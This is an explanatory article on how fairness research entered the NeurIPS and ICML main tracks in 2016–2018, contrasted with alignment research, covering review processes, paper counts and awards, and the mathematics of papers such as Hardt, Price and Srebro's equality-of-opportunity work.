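# Fairness research in the main tracks of NeurIPS and ICML, 2016–2018, compared with alignment research

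## What were the main track, fairness research and alignment research in 2016?

Fairness research in machine learning studies how systems that learn from data come to treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to define, measure and reduce the difference. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Both fields were small in 2016, and researchers in both sought an audience at the same two annual conferences, NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NeurIPS since November 2018) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Over the next two years, fairness research moved from workshops into the main programmes of both conferences, and in 2018 a fairness paper won a best-paper award at ICML. People who describe this shift often add that alignment research stayed in the workshops.

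### How the conferences chose papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, while researchers in many other sciences would send theirs to journals. A conference's main track consists of the papers that pass its peer review and appear in its proceedings. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes how the conference reviewed that year's 2,425 submissions. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names. One hundred area chairs, whose job resembles that of a journal's associate editor, knew both sets of names and typically handled 20 to 30 submissions each. Most papers went to six reviewers, whom the organisers found partly with software that compared a paper's text with a reviewer's academic profile.

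Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact or usefulness, and clarity. A 3 meant a paper good enough for a poster (the top 30% of submissions), a 4 a paper good enough for a talk (the top 3%), and a 5 a candidate for an award (the top 0.1%). Authors could then write a rebuttal, though Shah and colleagues found that scores changed little afterwards. Area chairs made the decisions in pairs and took the hard cases to the two program chairs.

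NeurIPS accepted 568 papers in 2016, about 23% of submissions. The program chairs chose 45 of these for oral presentation, partly to show the range of the field and partly to introduce it to new ideas. At a poster session, the presenter stands beside a printed summary of the paper and explains it to visitors. A spotlight is a talk of a few minutes, usually accompanied by a poster. Like NeurIPS, ICML relied on reviewers and area chairs and published proceedings.

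Workshops are smaller meetings on one subject, attached to the conference. In 2014, the conference sessions ran from 9 to 11 December and the workshops filled the next two days (NIPS, 2014). Each workshop has its own organisers, who set its rules, usually lighter than those of the conference. For example, FAT/ML, the main fairness workshop, limited papers to four pages, had no archival proceedings and allowed the same work to be submitted elsewhere, but it still used double-blind review (FAT/ML, 2018).

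Because researchers could submit the same work to both a workshop and a conference, a workshop appearance is weak evidence that a paper failed to get in anywhere better. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* was among the short presentations at FAT/ML in November 2016, according to the schedule in Nuit Blanche's *videostream 3rd workshop on fairness* (2016), and appeared in the main track of NIPS only weeks later.

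Authors cared about the main track mostly because other people used it to judge them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), a study of NIPS 2014 by its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, warns that the number of papers a researcher has at "top-tier" conferences was becoming a proxy for quality, above all for people early in their careers, and that companies had begun to use it in performance reviews. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) adds that people look for such signals when they hire and when they decide what research to pursue, which gives acceptance some influence over the direction of a field. Grant committees read the same publication lists, so acceptance presumably affected funding as well.

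Acceptance to the main track depended partly on which reviewers a paper got. In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half the accepted papers. The sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence later estimated that between 38% and 62% would survive a rerun. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they also estimated that about half the variation in scores came from opinions the other reviewers did not share. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that when the 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment at a much larger conference, they again found that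 about half the accepted papers would have changed.

We can learn little from the fate of any single paper, on fairness or on alignment, and more from patterns over many papers, though these also need careful interpretation. Shah and colleagues found no observable bias towards any research area among the papers that NIPS accepted in 2016, which is some evidence that reviewers did not favour whole subjects. But their data covered only submitted papers, so a field whose members never submitted to the main track would be missing from it even if reviewers were unbiased. The instructions to reviewers could also matter. In 2014 the program chairs told reviewers to consider whether a submission was "a complete piece of work, or merely a position paper", which might have counted against papers from a young field with more arguments than experiments.

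### Classifiers, groups and rates

Most fairness papers of the period concern binary classifiers, which sort cases into a positive and a negative class. For example, a lender might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The classifier gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the lender approves everyone with 0.8. The applicants belong to two groups that differ in a protected attribute, A, which is a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not discriminate. The counts below are invented, with 100 applicants in each group.

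| Group | Approved (score 0.8), repays | Approved (score 0.8), defaults | Refused (score 0.2), would repay | Refused (score 0.2), would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| A = 1 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier marks positive. In group A = 0, 50 people would repay and the lender approves 40 of them, or 80%. In group A = 1, the lender approves 16 of 32, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier marks positive. It is 20% in group A = 0 (10 of 50) and about 6% in group A = 1 (4 of 68). A creditworthy applicant from group A = 1 thus has a much worse chance of getting a loan than an equally creditworthy applicant from group A = 0.

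Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate. The lender violates it by approving 50% of applicants in one group and 20% in the other.

Scores are calibrated if, in every group, the outcome occurs with frequency s among people given a score of s. The lender's scores are perfectly calibrated. Among people with a score of 0.8, 40 of 50 repay in one group and 16 of 20 in the other, which is 80% in both. Among those with a score of 0.2, 10 of 50 and 16 of 80 would repay, which is 20% in both. The approval rates and both error rates still differ between the groups.

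Suppose the lender now wants demographic parity and approves 30 more people from the group A = 1, all with a score of 0.2. About 6 of them will repay and 24 will default. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%, but the false positive rate in the group A = 1 rises from 6% to about 41%, twice that of the other group. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that such conflicts are general and that, outside trivial cases, nobody can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the share of positive predictions that prove right across groups at the same time.

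A real lender never learns the values in the last two columns of the table, because it can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan. The lender also can't make its decisions fair just by deleting A from the data, since other attributes may be correlated with A. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) lists postcodes as a possible proxy for race and working hours as a possible proxy for gender.

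### Fairness research before 2016

Caton and Haas trace a first wave of fairness research to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers studied bias in educational tests and hiring. Those researchers proposed many of the definitions that machine learning researchers use now and found that some of them conflict, but reached no consensus.

Fairness research in computer science began in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Chouldechova and Roth trace a "trickle" of papers back to at least 2008, when Dino Pedreschi and colleagues published on what they called discrimination-aware data mining. Some later researchers changed the training data. In 2009, Kamiran and Calders used a simple classifier to rank the examples by their estimated probability of a positive label. They relabelled the highest-ranked negatives from the protected group as positive, changing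 just enough to give the two groups equal rates of positive labels, and trained a new classifier on the result. Other researchers left the data unchanged and added a penalty for discrimination to the quantity that the classifier minimises in training. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues brought the subject to theoretical computer science with the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment.

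In *Learning Fair Representations* (ICML 2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues tried to satisfy the group and individual criteria together. They imagined an impartial party that converts each person's record into a new representation that hides the protected attribute, and a vendor, such as a bank, that may build classifiers only on that representation.

In their method the representation is a set of K prototypes, which are points in the same space as the people. Each person x belongs to every prototype with some probability, larger the closer the prototype v<sub>k</sub> is:

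P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v<sub>k</sub>)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−d(x, v<sub>j</sub>))

where d is a distance and Z the prototype. The training procedure moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α L<sub>z</sub> + β L<sub>x</sub> + γ L<sub>y</sub>

L<sub>z</sub> adds up, over all prototypes, the gap between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each one. L<sub>x</sub> is the error in reconstructing the original records from the prototypes, so it penalises lost information. L<sub>y</sub> is the error in predicting the outcome. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts. A person's prediction is a weighted average of one number per prototype, with that person's probabilities as the weights. If L<sub>z</sub> is zero, the two groups therefore have the same average prediction, which is demographic parity at the level of predicted probabilities.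 The individual criterion is supported more loosely, because people with similar records are close to the same prototypes and so tend to get similar predictions.

Zemel and colleagues tested this on three datasets, covering credit, income and hospital stays, and reported good results compared with earlier methods. They also knew that an employer could meet the group criterion by deliberately interviewing unqualified members of a protected group, expecting them to fail.

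The paper's date and venue matter more to the history of the two fields than its method. It was entirely about fairness and appeared in the ICML proceedings in 2013, so the main track was not closed to fairness research before 2016. One accepted paper doesn't show how receptive the track was, though, because we can't tell from it how many others reviewers rejected. Its familiar form probably helped. The paper treats fairness as one more term in a loss function and compares accuracy on public datasets, as other ICML papers do.

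Getting a workshop took longer. In a talk for ICML's Test of Time, which looks back at papers from ten years before, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) recalled that Zemel, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had proposed a fairness workshop for NIPS 2012. The workshop chair told them that the major concern was the size of its audience.

Barocas and Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they presented it as a response to a White House review of big data from earlier that year, which had warned of discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, and called for more technical expertise to stop them. The questions NeurIPS lists for the workshop range from the mathematical (which formal fairness properties are meaningful?) to the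 practical (how can one test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy?). An attendee's report, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), describes people from law, computer science and policy exchanging ideas.

FAT/ML moved from NIPS to other venues. According to CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, the third workshop, in 2016, took place in New York alongside a conference on data transparency. The fifth was at ICML 2018 in Stockholm. By 2016 the subject had also reached the newspapers, after the news organisation ProPublica investigated a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

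In February 2018 the workshop's community started its own conference, FAT* (since renamed FAccT). It met at New York University on 23 and 24 February, with Barocas as general chair. The organisers of FAT* (2018) announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees, with funding from the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research, among others. The conference covered a wider range of subjects than NIPS or ICML. Its call for papers included a track for law, policy and social science, and authors could choose to publish only an abstract. danah boyd, who co-chaired that track, explained on a mailing list that this left them free to send the full paper to a journal. But the conference overlapped heavily with the machine learning conferences. FAccT's list of chairs for that year includes Aaron Roth, Michael Kearns and Alexandra Chouldechova, who all worked on the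 mathematics of fairness, and PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) appeared in the same series as ICML's proceedings.

Chouldechova and Roth wrote in October 2018 that fairness had gone from a niche topic to a major subfield of machine learning in two years. Caton and Haas see a clear rise in papers from 2016 and 2017, though they counted only the works their survey cites.

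### Alignment research at the time

Alignment researchers worried instead that a system very good at pursuing an objective could do great harm if its designers specified the objective wrongly, and that the harm might grow with the system's abilities. In 2016 they more often spoke of "value alignment" or "long-term safety". Some of the technical work aimed at systems that learn what people want instead of being given a fixed goal, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Other work dealt with corrigibility, the ability of people to step in and correct a system after it is built. The few researchers in the field worked in Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and small teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Philanthropists concerned with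 risks to human survival funded some of the work. In 2021 the field, which *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) calls AI safety, still had no independent conference, though workshops and panels on it were by then a regular part of NeurIPS and ICML.

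## Which fairness papers did the main tracks accept, and how were they honoured?

NIPS accepted three papers on fairness in 2016 and nine in 2017, and ICML accepted at least eight in 2018, out of hundreds of papers in each programme. Fairness papers made up a larger share of the awards at ICML in 2018, where they were two of the five papers honoured.

### Counting the papers

A paper counts here if its title shows that it is mainly about learning systems treating people unfairly. The word "bias" alone isn't enough, because statisticians use it for any systematic error. For example, *A Bayesian Method for Reducing Bias in Neural Representational Similarity Analysis* (NIPS 2016) is about brain data.

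The 2016 titles come from ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2016*, which has 569 entries, one more than the conference's own figure. The 2017 titles come from NeurIPS (2017), and that year's total comes from the programme chairs' slides, NIPS (2017). The ICML 2018 count covers the conference's two sessions of fairness papers, and the total comes from the conference book, ICML (2018).

| Conference | Accepted papers | On fairness | Share |
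|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 569 | 3 | 0.5% |
| NIPS 2017 | 679 | 9 | 1.3% |
| ICML 2018 | 621 | at least 8 | at least 1.3% |

The rule misses fairness papers whose titles don't show that they are about fairness. *Satisfying Real-World Goals with Dataset Constraints* (NIPS 2016), for example, treats fairness as one of several goals a classifier might have to meet. Including it would raise the 2016 count to four, or 0.7%. The ICML figure is a minimum, because it excludes any fairness papers in other sessions.

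The number of accepted fairness papers tripled from three in 2016 to nine in 2017, but both numbers are small. Even if an accepted paper were equally likely to be about fairness in either year, 2017 would have nine or more of the twelve about one time in eight. The counts also don't show whether reviewers became more favourable to fairness papers or researchers submitted more of them. Submissions to NIPS rose by about a third between the two years, to 3,240, while the acceptance rate fell to 21%, and nobody has published how many of the rejected papers were about fairness.

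Chouldechova and Roth's description of fairness in 2018 as a major subfield is therefore hard to reconcile with its small share of main-track papers. The description better fits the variety of those papers. The three from 2016 covered classification, bandits and word embeddings, and by 2017 there were also papers on clustering, recommender systems and causal inference.

| Conference | Paper | Contribution |
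|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* | Adjusts any trained predictor to remove discrimination, under a new definition |
| NIPS 2016 | *Fairness in Learning: Classic and Contextual Bandits* | Measures what fairness costs a system that learns by trial and error |
| NIPS 2016 | *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* | Finds and reduces gender stereotypes in word embeddings |
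| ICML 2017 | *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* | Extends the bandit definition to actions with long-term effects |
| NIPS 2017 | *On Fairness and Calibration* | Shows that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error constraint |
| NIPS 2017 | *Recycling Privileged Learning and Distribution Matching for Fairness* | Uses the protected attribute in training but not in later decisions |
| NIPS 2017 | *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* | Defines discrimination by the causal paths from attribute to decision |
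| NIPS 2017 | *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* | Replaces equal rates with outcomes that each group would prefer |
| NIPS 2017 | *When Worlds Collide* | Seeks fair predictions when people disagree about the causal model |
| NIPS 2017 | *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* | Builds clusters in which the groups stay balanced |
| NIPS 2017 | *Counterfactual Fairness* | Compares a decision with the one the same person would get in another group |
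| NIPS 2017 | *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* | Alters training data to reduce discrimination while limiting the distortion |
| NIPS 2017 | *Beyond Parity: Fairness Objectives for Collaborative Filtering* | Measures and penalises unfairness in recommendations |
| NeurIPS 2018 | *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* | Splits a gap in error rates into causes with different remedies |

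ICML 2017 and NeurIPS 2018 have one example each in this table, not a full count.

Most papers at NIPS got a poster and no talk. In 2017 there were 40 orals, 112 spotlights and 527 posters. ICML 2018 gave every accepted paper both a talk and a poster, so its talks differed only in length. Its sessions *Society Impacts of Machine Learning 1* and *Society Impacts of Machine Learning 2* each had two 20-minute talks and two 10-minute talks.

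| ICML 2018 paper | Talk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* | 20 min | Asks whether fairness criteria help the groups they protect over time |
| *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* | 20 min | Protects minorities without knowing who belongs to them |
| *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* | 10 min | Predicts numbers, not classes, at a chosen level of fairness |
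| *Fair and Diverse DPP-Based Data Summarization* | 10 min | Picks small samples of data that are both diverse and fair |
| *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* | 20 min | Turns fair classification into a series of ordinary learning problems |
| *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* | 20 min | Relaxes the principle of treating similar people similarly so that it carries over to new people |
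| *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* | 10 min | Checks fairness for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together |
| *Blind Justice* | 10 min | Trains and checks fair models on encrypted protected attributes |

Half of these talks were long, compared with about a third of those in the opening sessions of ICML's timetable, but with only eight papers, the difference means very little.

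Four researchers account for nine of the 22 papers in the two tables. Moritz Hardt was an author of three, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth wrote another three with various colleagues, and Matt Kusner was an author of three more. A field this concentrated can grow quickly in the proceedings when a few productive groups take it up, without a broad change in what other machine learning researchers study.

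### What six of the papers did

In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector so that words with similar uses lie close together. Differences between vectors can capture relations between words. For example, the difference between "man" and "king" roughly matches the difference between "woman" and "queen". The researchers found that vectors trained on news articles also produced analogies like the one in the title.

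They estimated a gender direction, g, from pairs such as "he" and "she". For words that ought to be neutral, such as "programmer", they then removed the part of the vector that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

where w is the word's vector and g has length one. They rescaled the result and left words such as "grandmother", which are gendered by definition, out of this step. They also adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. This paper had no lender and no applicants, only a flaw in a component that many other systems used.

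Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, in *Fairness in Learning* (2016), took up a problem close to that of the lender who never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and observes the reward of only the one it picked. Arms could stand for applicants from different groups. Joseph and colleagues required that the learner, with high probability, never favour a worse arm over a better one. If μ<sub>i</sub> is the true average reward of arm i and π<sub>i</sub> the learner's current probability of picking it, then in every round and for every pair of arms:

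π<sub>i</sub> > π<sub>j</sub> only if μ<sub>i</sub> > μ<sub>j</sub>

At the start the learner has no data on the arms, so it must pick each with equal probability. As it gathers data, it computes a confidence interval for each arm's average reward. It starts from the arm with the highest upper limit, adds every arm whose interval overlaps that one, then every arm whose interval overlaps one of those, and so on, and picks at random from the resulting chain. It excludes an arm only when the data clearly separate it from those in the chain.

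With this caution, the guaranteed limit on lost reward grows with the cube of the number of arms. Joseph and colleagues proved that any fair learner must lose reward of that order, much more than an ordinary learner loses. Unlike demographic parity, the definition allows very unequal approval rates if one group repays less often. It rules out only unequal treatment that the learner can't yet justify from its data.

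In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary bandit problems, a choice can change the options that come later, as when a loan today affects who is creditworthy next year. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), therefore compared actions by their long-term reward. They proved that a learner bound by the exact rule may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states (the situations it can be in) before it does nearly as well as possible. With an approximate rule, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states.

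Two of the 2017 papers proposed alternatives to equal rates between groups. A lender can reach parity by approving fewer people from the better-off group, which helps nobody directly. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), Zafar, Valera and colleagues drew on economics to define fairness by what each group would choose for itself. Under preferred treatment, each group does at least as well with its own decision rule as it would with the other group's. Under preferred impact, each group does at least as well as it would under parity. If parity would mean approving 30% of both groups, then approving 50% of one and 35% of the other satisfies preferred impact. Someone who objects to the inequality itself would still have no reason to accept the 15-point gap.

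Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), started from the individual. They called a decision fair if a person would have received the same one in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Their definition requires that, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′ of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

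Here Ŷ is the prediction, X the person's other recorded attributes, and U the unobserved background factors. To check the condition, an analyst needs a causal model of how these variables affect each other. The analyst infers the likely values of U from the person's record, changes A in the model, works out how the other attributes would change, and predicts again.

This goes further than deleting A from the data. If discrimination lowered someone's test score, the analyst has to work out what the score would have been without it. Kusner and colleagues demonstrated the approach by predicting success in law school. But the answer depends on the causal model, and data alone usually can't show which model is right. Kusner and his co-authors addressed this problem in *When Worlds Collide*, at the same conference, by looking for predictions that are approximately fair under several models at once.

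In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag asked where unequal error rates come from. They split the gap between two groups' expected errors into three parts:

gap in error = gap in bias + gap in variance + gap in noise

Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit a group's pattern, and a richer model could reduce it. Variance is error from the chance makeup of a limited training sample, and more examples from the badly served group could reduce it. Noise is error that remains however well the model uses the available attributes, and new, more informative attributes could reduce it. Chen and colleagues argued that collecting better data is often preferable to constraining the model, because a constraint can equalise errors by making predictions worse for the better-served group.

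### Keywords and session names

Conference organisers ask authors to label their papers by subject, and the labels show how much recognition the organisers give each field. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) had five keywords: privacy, anonymity and security; game theory and econometrics; learning theory; "other" classification; and "other" machine learning topics. None of these mentions fairness, the paper's subject. This suggests that no fairness keyword existed, since Hardt, Price and Srebro had every reason to use one, but a single paper can't prove it.

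A year later, NeurIPS had a keyword for fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) is listed under "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency", the same three words as in the FAT/ML workshop's name. The NeurIPS 2017 subject list appears to repeat each keyword once for every paper that used it, and this one occurs 11 times, about as often as the privacy keyword. That is two more than the nine fairness papers counted by title, perhaps because the keyword also suits work on explaining a model's predictions.

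The new keyword is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because many other topics got one at the same time. The programme chairs expanded the list of subject areas by 150% that year, to 156, so there must have been about 62 in 2016. Hanna Wallach, a programme co-chair in 2017, co-wrote *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, so at least one organiser knew the field.

The 2017 keyword list has no entry for safety, alignment or human values, so an alignment paper would have had to appear under its method, such as reinforcement learning. If the list leaves out keywords that no accepted paper used, a safety keyword might have existed, but readers still had no way to find such papers by subject in the published programme. The gap is weak evidence of how many alignment papers NIPS accepted, since a paper can get in under any label, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*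 did.

In 2018, ICML held two sessions called "Society Impacts of Machine Learning". The name could have covered work on jobs, privacy or safety, but all eight papers were on fairness. In 2019 the conference had a session called "Fairness", with ten papers. Several of them built directly on main-track papers from the previous three years. One made private versions of Hardt and colleagues' 2016 method and the 2018 reductions approach.

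### Awards

One of the two best papers at ICML 2018 was *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt. It showed that common fairness criteria can harm the groups they are supposed to protect. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Tatsunori Hashimoto, Megha Srivastava, Hongseok Namkoong and Percy Liang, was one of three runners-up. The two papers were consecutive talks in the same session.

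If only eight of ICML's 621 papers were about fairness and its five award papers had been picked at random, the probability of two or more fairness papers winning would have been about 1 in 700, so chance is a poor explanation. The judges may have found these papers unusually good, or may have wanted to encourage work on the subject, but we can't tell which from the list of winners.

The other best paper was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It broke several published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Many people count such work as AI safety in a broad sense, though it isn't about giving a system the right objective. Both best papers showed that remedies proposed by other researchers could fail, and by 2018 fairness research had enough accepted remedies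 for a paper of that kind to matter.

The runner-up also used an established mathematical technique, distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst of many possible populations close to the observed one. Namkoong had already won a best-paper award at NIPS 2017, with John Duchi, for *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, which draws on the same technique but isn't about fairness. The other two best papers at NIPS that year weren't about fairness either. One was about games with hidden information, such as poker, and the other was about a statistical test of how well a model fits data.

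One fairness paper, by Zemel and colleagues in 2013, has already won ICML's Test of Time award. NIPS also honours papers after about ten years, and gave its 2017 award to a paper from 2007. The fairness papers from NIPS 2016 will reach that age in December 2026, and those from ICML 2018 in 2028.

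## What did the 2016 equality-of-opportunity paper define and prove?

Of the three fairness papers at NIPS 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* comes closest to the problem of the lender that approves creditworthy applicants more often in one group than in the other. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two definitions of non-discrimination and a way to make any trained classifier satisfy them without retraining it. Hardt was at Google, Price at the University of Texas at Austin and Srebro at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Price did part of the work at OpenAI, which had one of the few alignment teams at the time.

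### The case against demographic parity

Many earlier papers had used demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues rejected it for two reasons, both credited to a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. The first is that parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another. A bank with little data on a minority might approve the best 30% of majority applicants and a random 30% of minority applicants. The approval rates match, but creditworthy minority applicants are much less likely to be approved than creditworthy majority applicants, and many of the minority applicants who get loans will default.

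The other reason is that parity can rule out perfect predictions. Among the lender's 200 applicants, 50 of the 100 in one group would repay and 32 of the 100 in the other. A lender that knew who would repay would approve exactly those 82 people, which would violate parity. To comply, it could refuse 18 people in the first group who would repay or approve 18 in the second who would default. In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a blog post about the paper, Hardt (2016) gave the example of heart failure, which is much more common in men than in women, so a useful predictor has to flag more men.

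This second argument holds only if the outcome is the right thing to predict. If repayment rates differ because of past discrimination, someone could reasonably prefer that a lender satisfy parity rather than reproduce the difference. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt allow that parity might be the right goal in some contexts.

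### Equalized odds and equality of opportunity

Let Y be the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction, with 1 standing for the desirable result, such as repaying a loan. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ is independent of A given Y. In other words, for someone who already knows whether a person will repay, the prediction carries no further information about the person's group. With two groups and two outcomes, this means:

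P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. The lender meets neither condition, because both rates are higher in group A = 0.

Equality of opportunity keeps only the equation for y = 1. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would default. This weaker requirement leaves the lender more room to make accurate decisions.

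A perfect predictor satisfies both definitions however much the groups' repayment rates differ, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in each group. Hardt and colleagues considered this a major advantage over parity, since researchers who make predictors more accurate also move towards fairness. But a lender who approves everyone, or flips a coin for each applicant, also satisfies equalized odds, so the definitions are helpful only alongside a measure of how good the decisions are. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in the same year that equalized odds generally conflicts with calibration.

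### How to correct a classifier without retraining it

The method treats the trained classifier as a black box. An analyst uses a sample of people with known predictions (Ŷ), groups (A) and outcomes (Y) to estimate how often each of the eight combinations occurs. The analyst doesn't need the features behind the predictions or the code that trained the model.

The corrected predictor, Ỹ, takes a person's original prediction and group and then accepts the person with some probability. In each group the analyst chooses two such probabilities, p<sub>1</sub> for people whom the classifier marked positive and p<sub>0</sub> for people whom it marked negative. If the classifier's false positive rate in the group is f and its true positive rate is t, the corrected rates are:

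new false positive rate = f p<sub>1</sub> + (1 − f) p<sub>0</sub>

new true positive rate = t p<sub>1</sub> + (1 − t) p<sub>0</sub>

Each decision rule can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Refusing everyone in the group gives (0, 0), and accepting everyone gives (1, 1). Following the classifier gives (f, t), and doing the opposite gives (1 − f, 1 − t). By randomising among these rules, the analyst can reach any point in the quadrilateral with these four corners, and no point outside it.

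Each group has its own quadrilateral. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so the analyst has to pick a point where the quadrilaterals overlap. The best one solves this problem:

minimise E[ℓ(Ỹ, Y)] over the four probabilities

subject to equal false positive rates, equal true positive rates, and every probability between 0 and 1

where ℓ is a loss function that gives the cost of each kind of mistake. The expected loss and the two rates are all linear in the four probabilities. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves easily. For equality of opportunity, the analyst drops the constraint on false positive rates, and the two groups' points only have to be at the same height on the graph.

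Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in the group A = 0, and rates of 0.3 and 0.6 in the group A = 1. Each group has 200 people, half of them positive, and both kinds of error count equally. The classifier is so much better for A = 0 that the quadrilateral for A = 1 lies inside the one for A = 0, so their overlap is the quadrilateral for A = 1. A linear program over this region has a best solution at a corner. Here that corner is (0.3, 0.6), with an error rate of 35%, compared with 50% for accepting or refusing everyone.

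The group A = 1 therefore keeps its original predictions, and the group A = 0 has to move to the same point:

0.2 p<sub>1</sub> + 0.8 p<sub>0</sub> = 0.3

0.8 p<sub>1</sub> + 0.2 p<sub>0</sub> = 0.6

The solution is p<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 and p<sub>0</sub> = 0.2. In group A = 0, the corrected predictor accepts a random 70% of the people the classifier marked positive and a random 20% of those it marked negative.

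### Scores and thresholds

Many systems score people, and someone then picks a threshold above which to accept them. A lower threshold accepts more of the actual positives but also more of the actual negatives. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

Hardt and colleagues drew one such curve for each group. To satisfy equality of opportunity, the lender can set a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match, without randomness. Equalized odds is harder because both the true and false positive rates must match. Simple thresholds can achieve this only where the groups' curves meet, which may be only at the useless end points where the lender accepts everyone or no one.

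As with the binary classifier, the lender can randomise. It sets two thresholds for a group, accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability. This lets it reach points under the group's curve as well as on it. The lender then picks the best point that lies under all the curves, so the group whose curve is lowest there limits performance for everyone. A drawback is that two people in the same group with the same score can get different decisions by chance.

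### When post-processing works well

A correction applied after training might seem certain to be worse than training a fair classifier from the start. Hardt and colleagues proved that it needn't be if the score is good enough. The ideal score, which statisticians call Bayes optimal, is each person's true probability of a positive outcome given everything on record:

R<sub>best</sub> = P(Y = 1 | X, A)

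where X is the person's other recorded features. They showed that an analyst can derive the best possible equalized-odds classifier from R<sub>best</sub> and A alone, and that the same is true for equality of opportunity.

This is because any fair classifier that uses all of a person's features can be turned into one that needs only the score R<sub>best</sub> and the group, with the same error rates in each group. The new classifier replaces the person's features with those of a random member of the same group with the same value of R<sub>best</sub>, then applies the old classifier. Everyone with that value has the same chance of a positive outcome, so the replacement leaves the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome unchanged.

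Real scores are never ideal, so the paper also bounds the damage from using a worse one, R. For each group and outcome, compare the share of people above a given threshold under R with the share under R<sub>best</sub>, and let d be the largest difference for any threshold. Then:

loss after correcting R ≤ loss of the best fair classifier + 2√2 d

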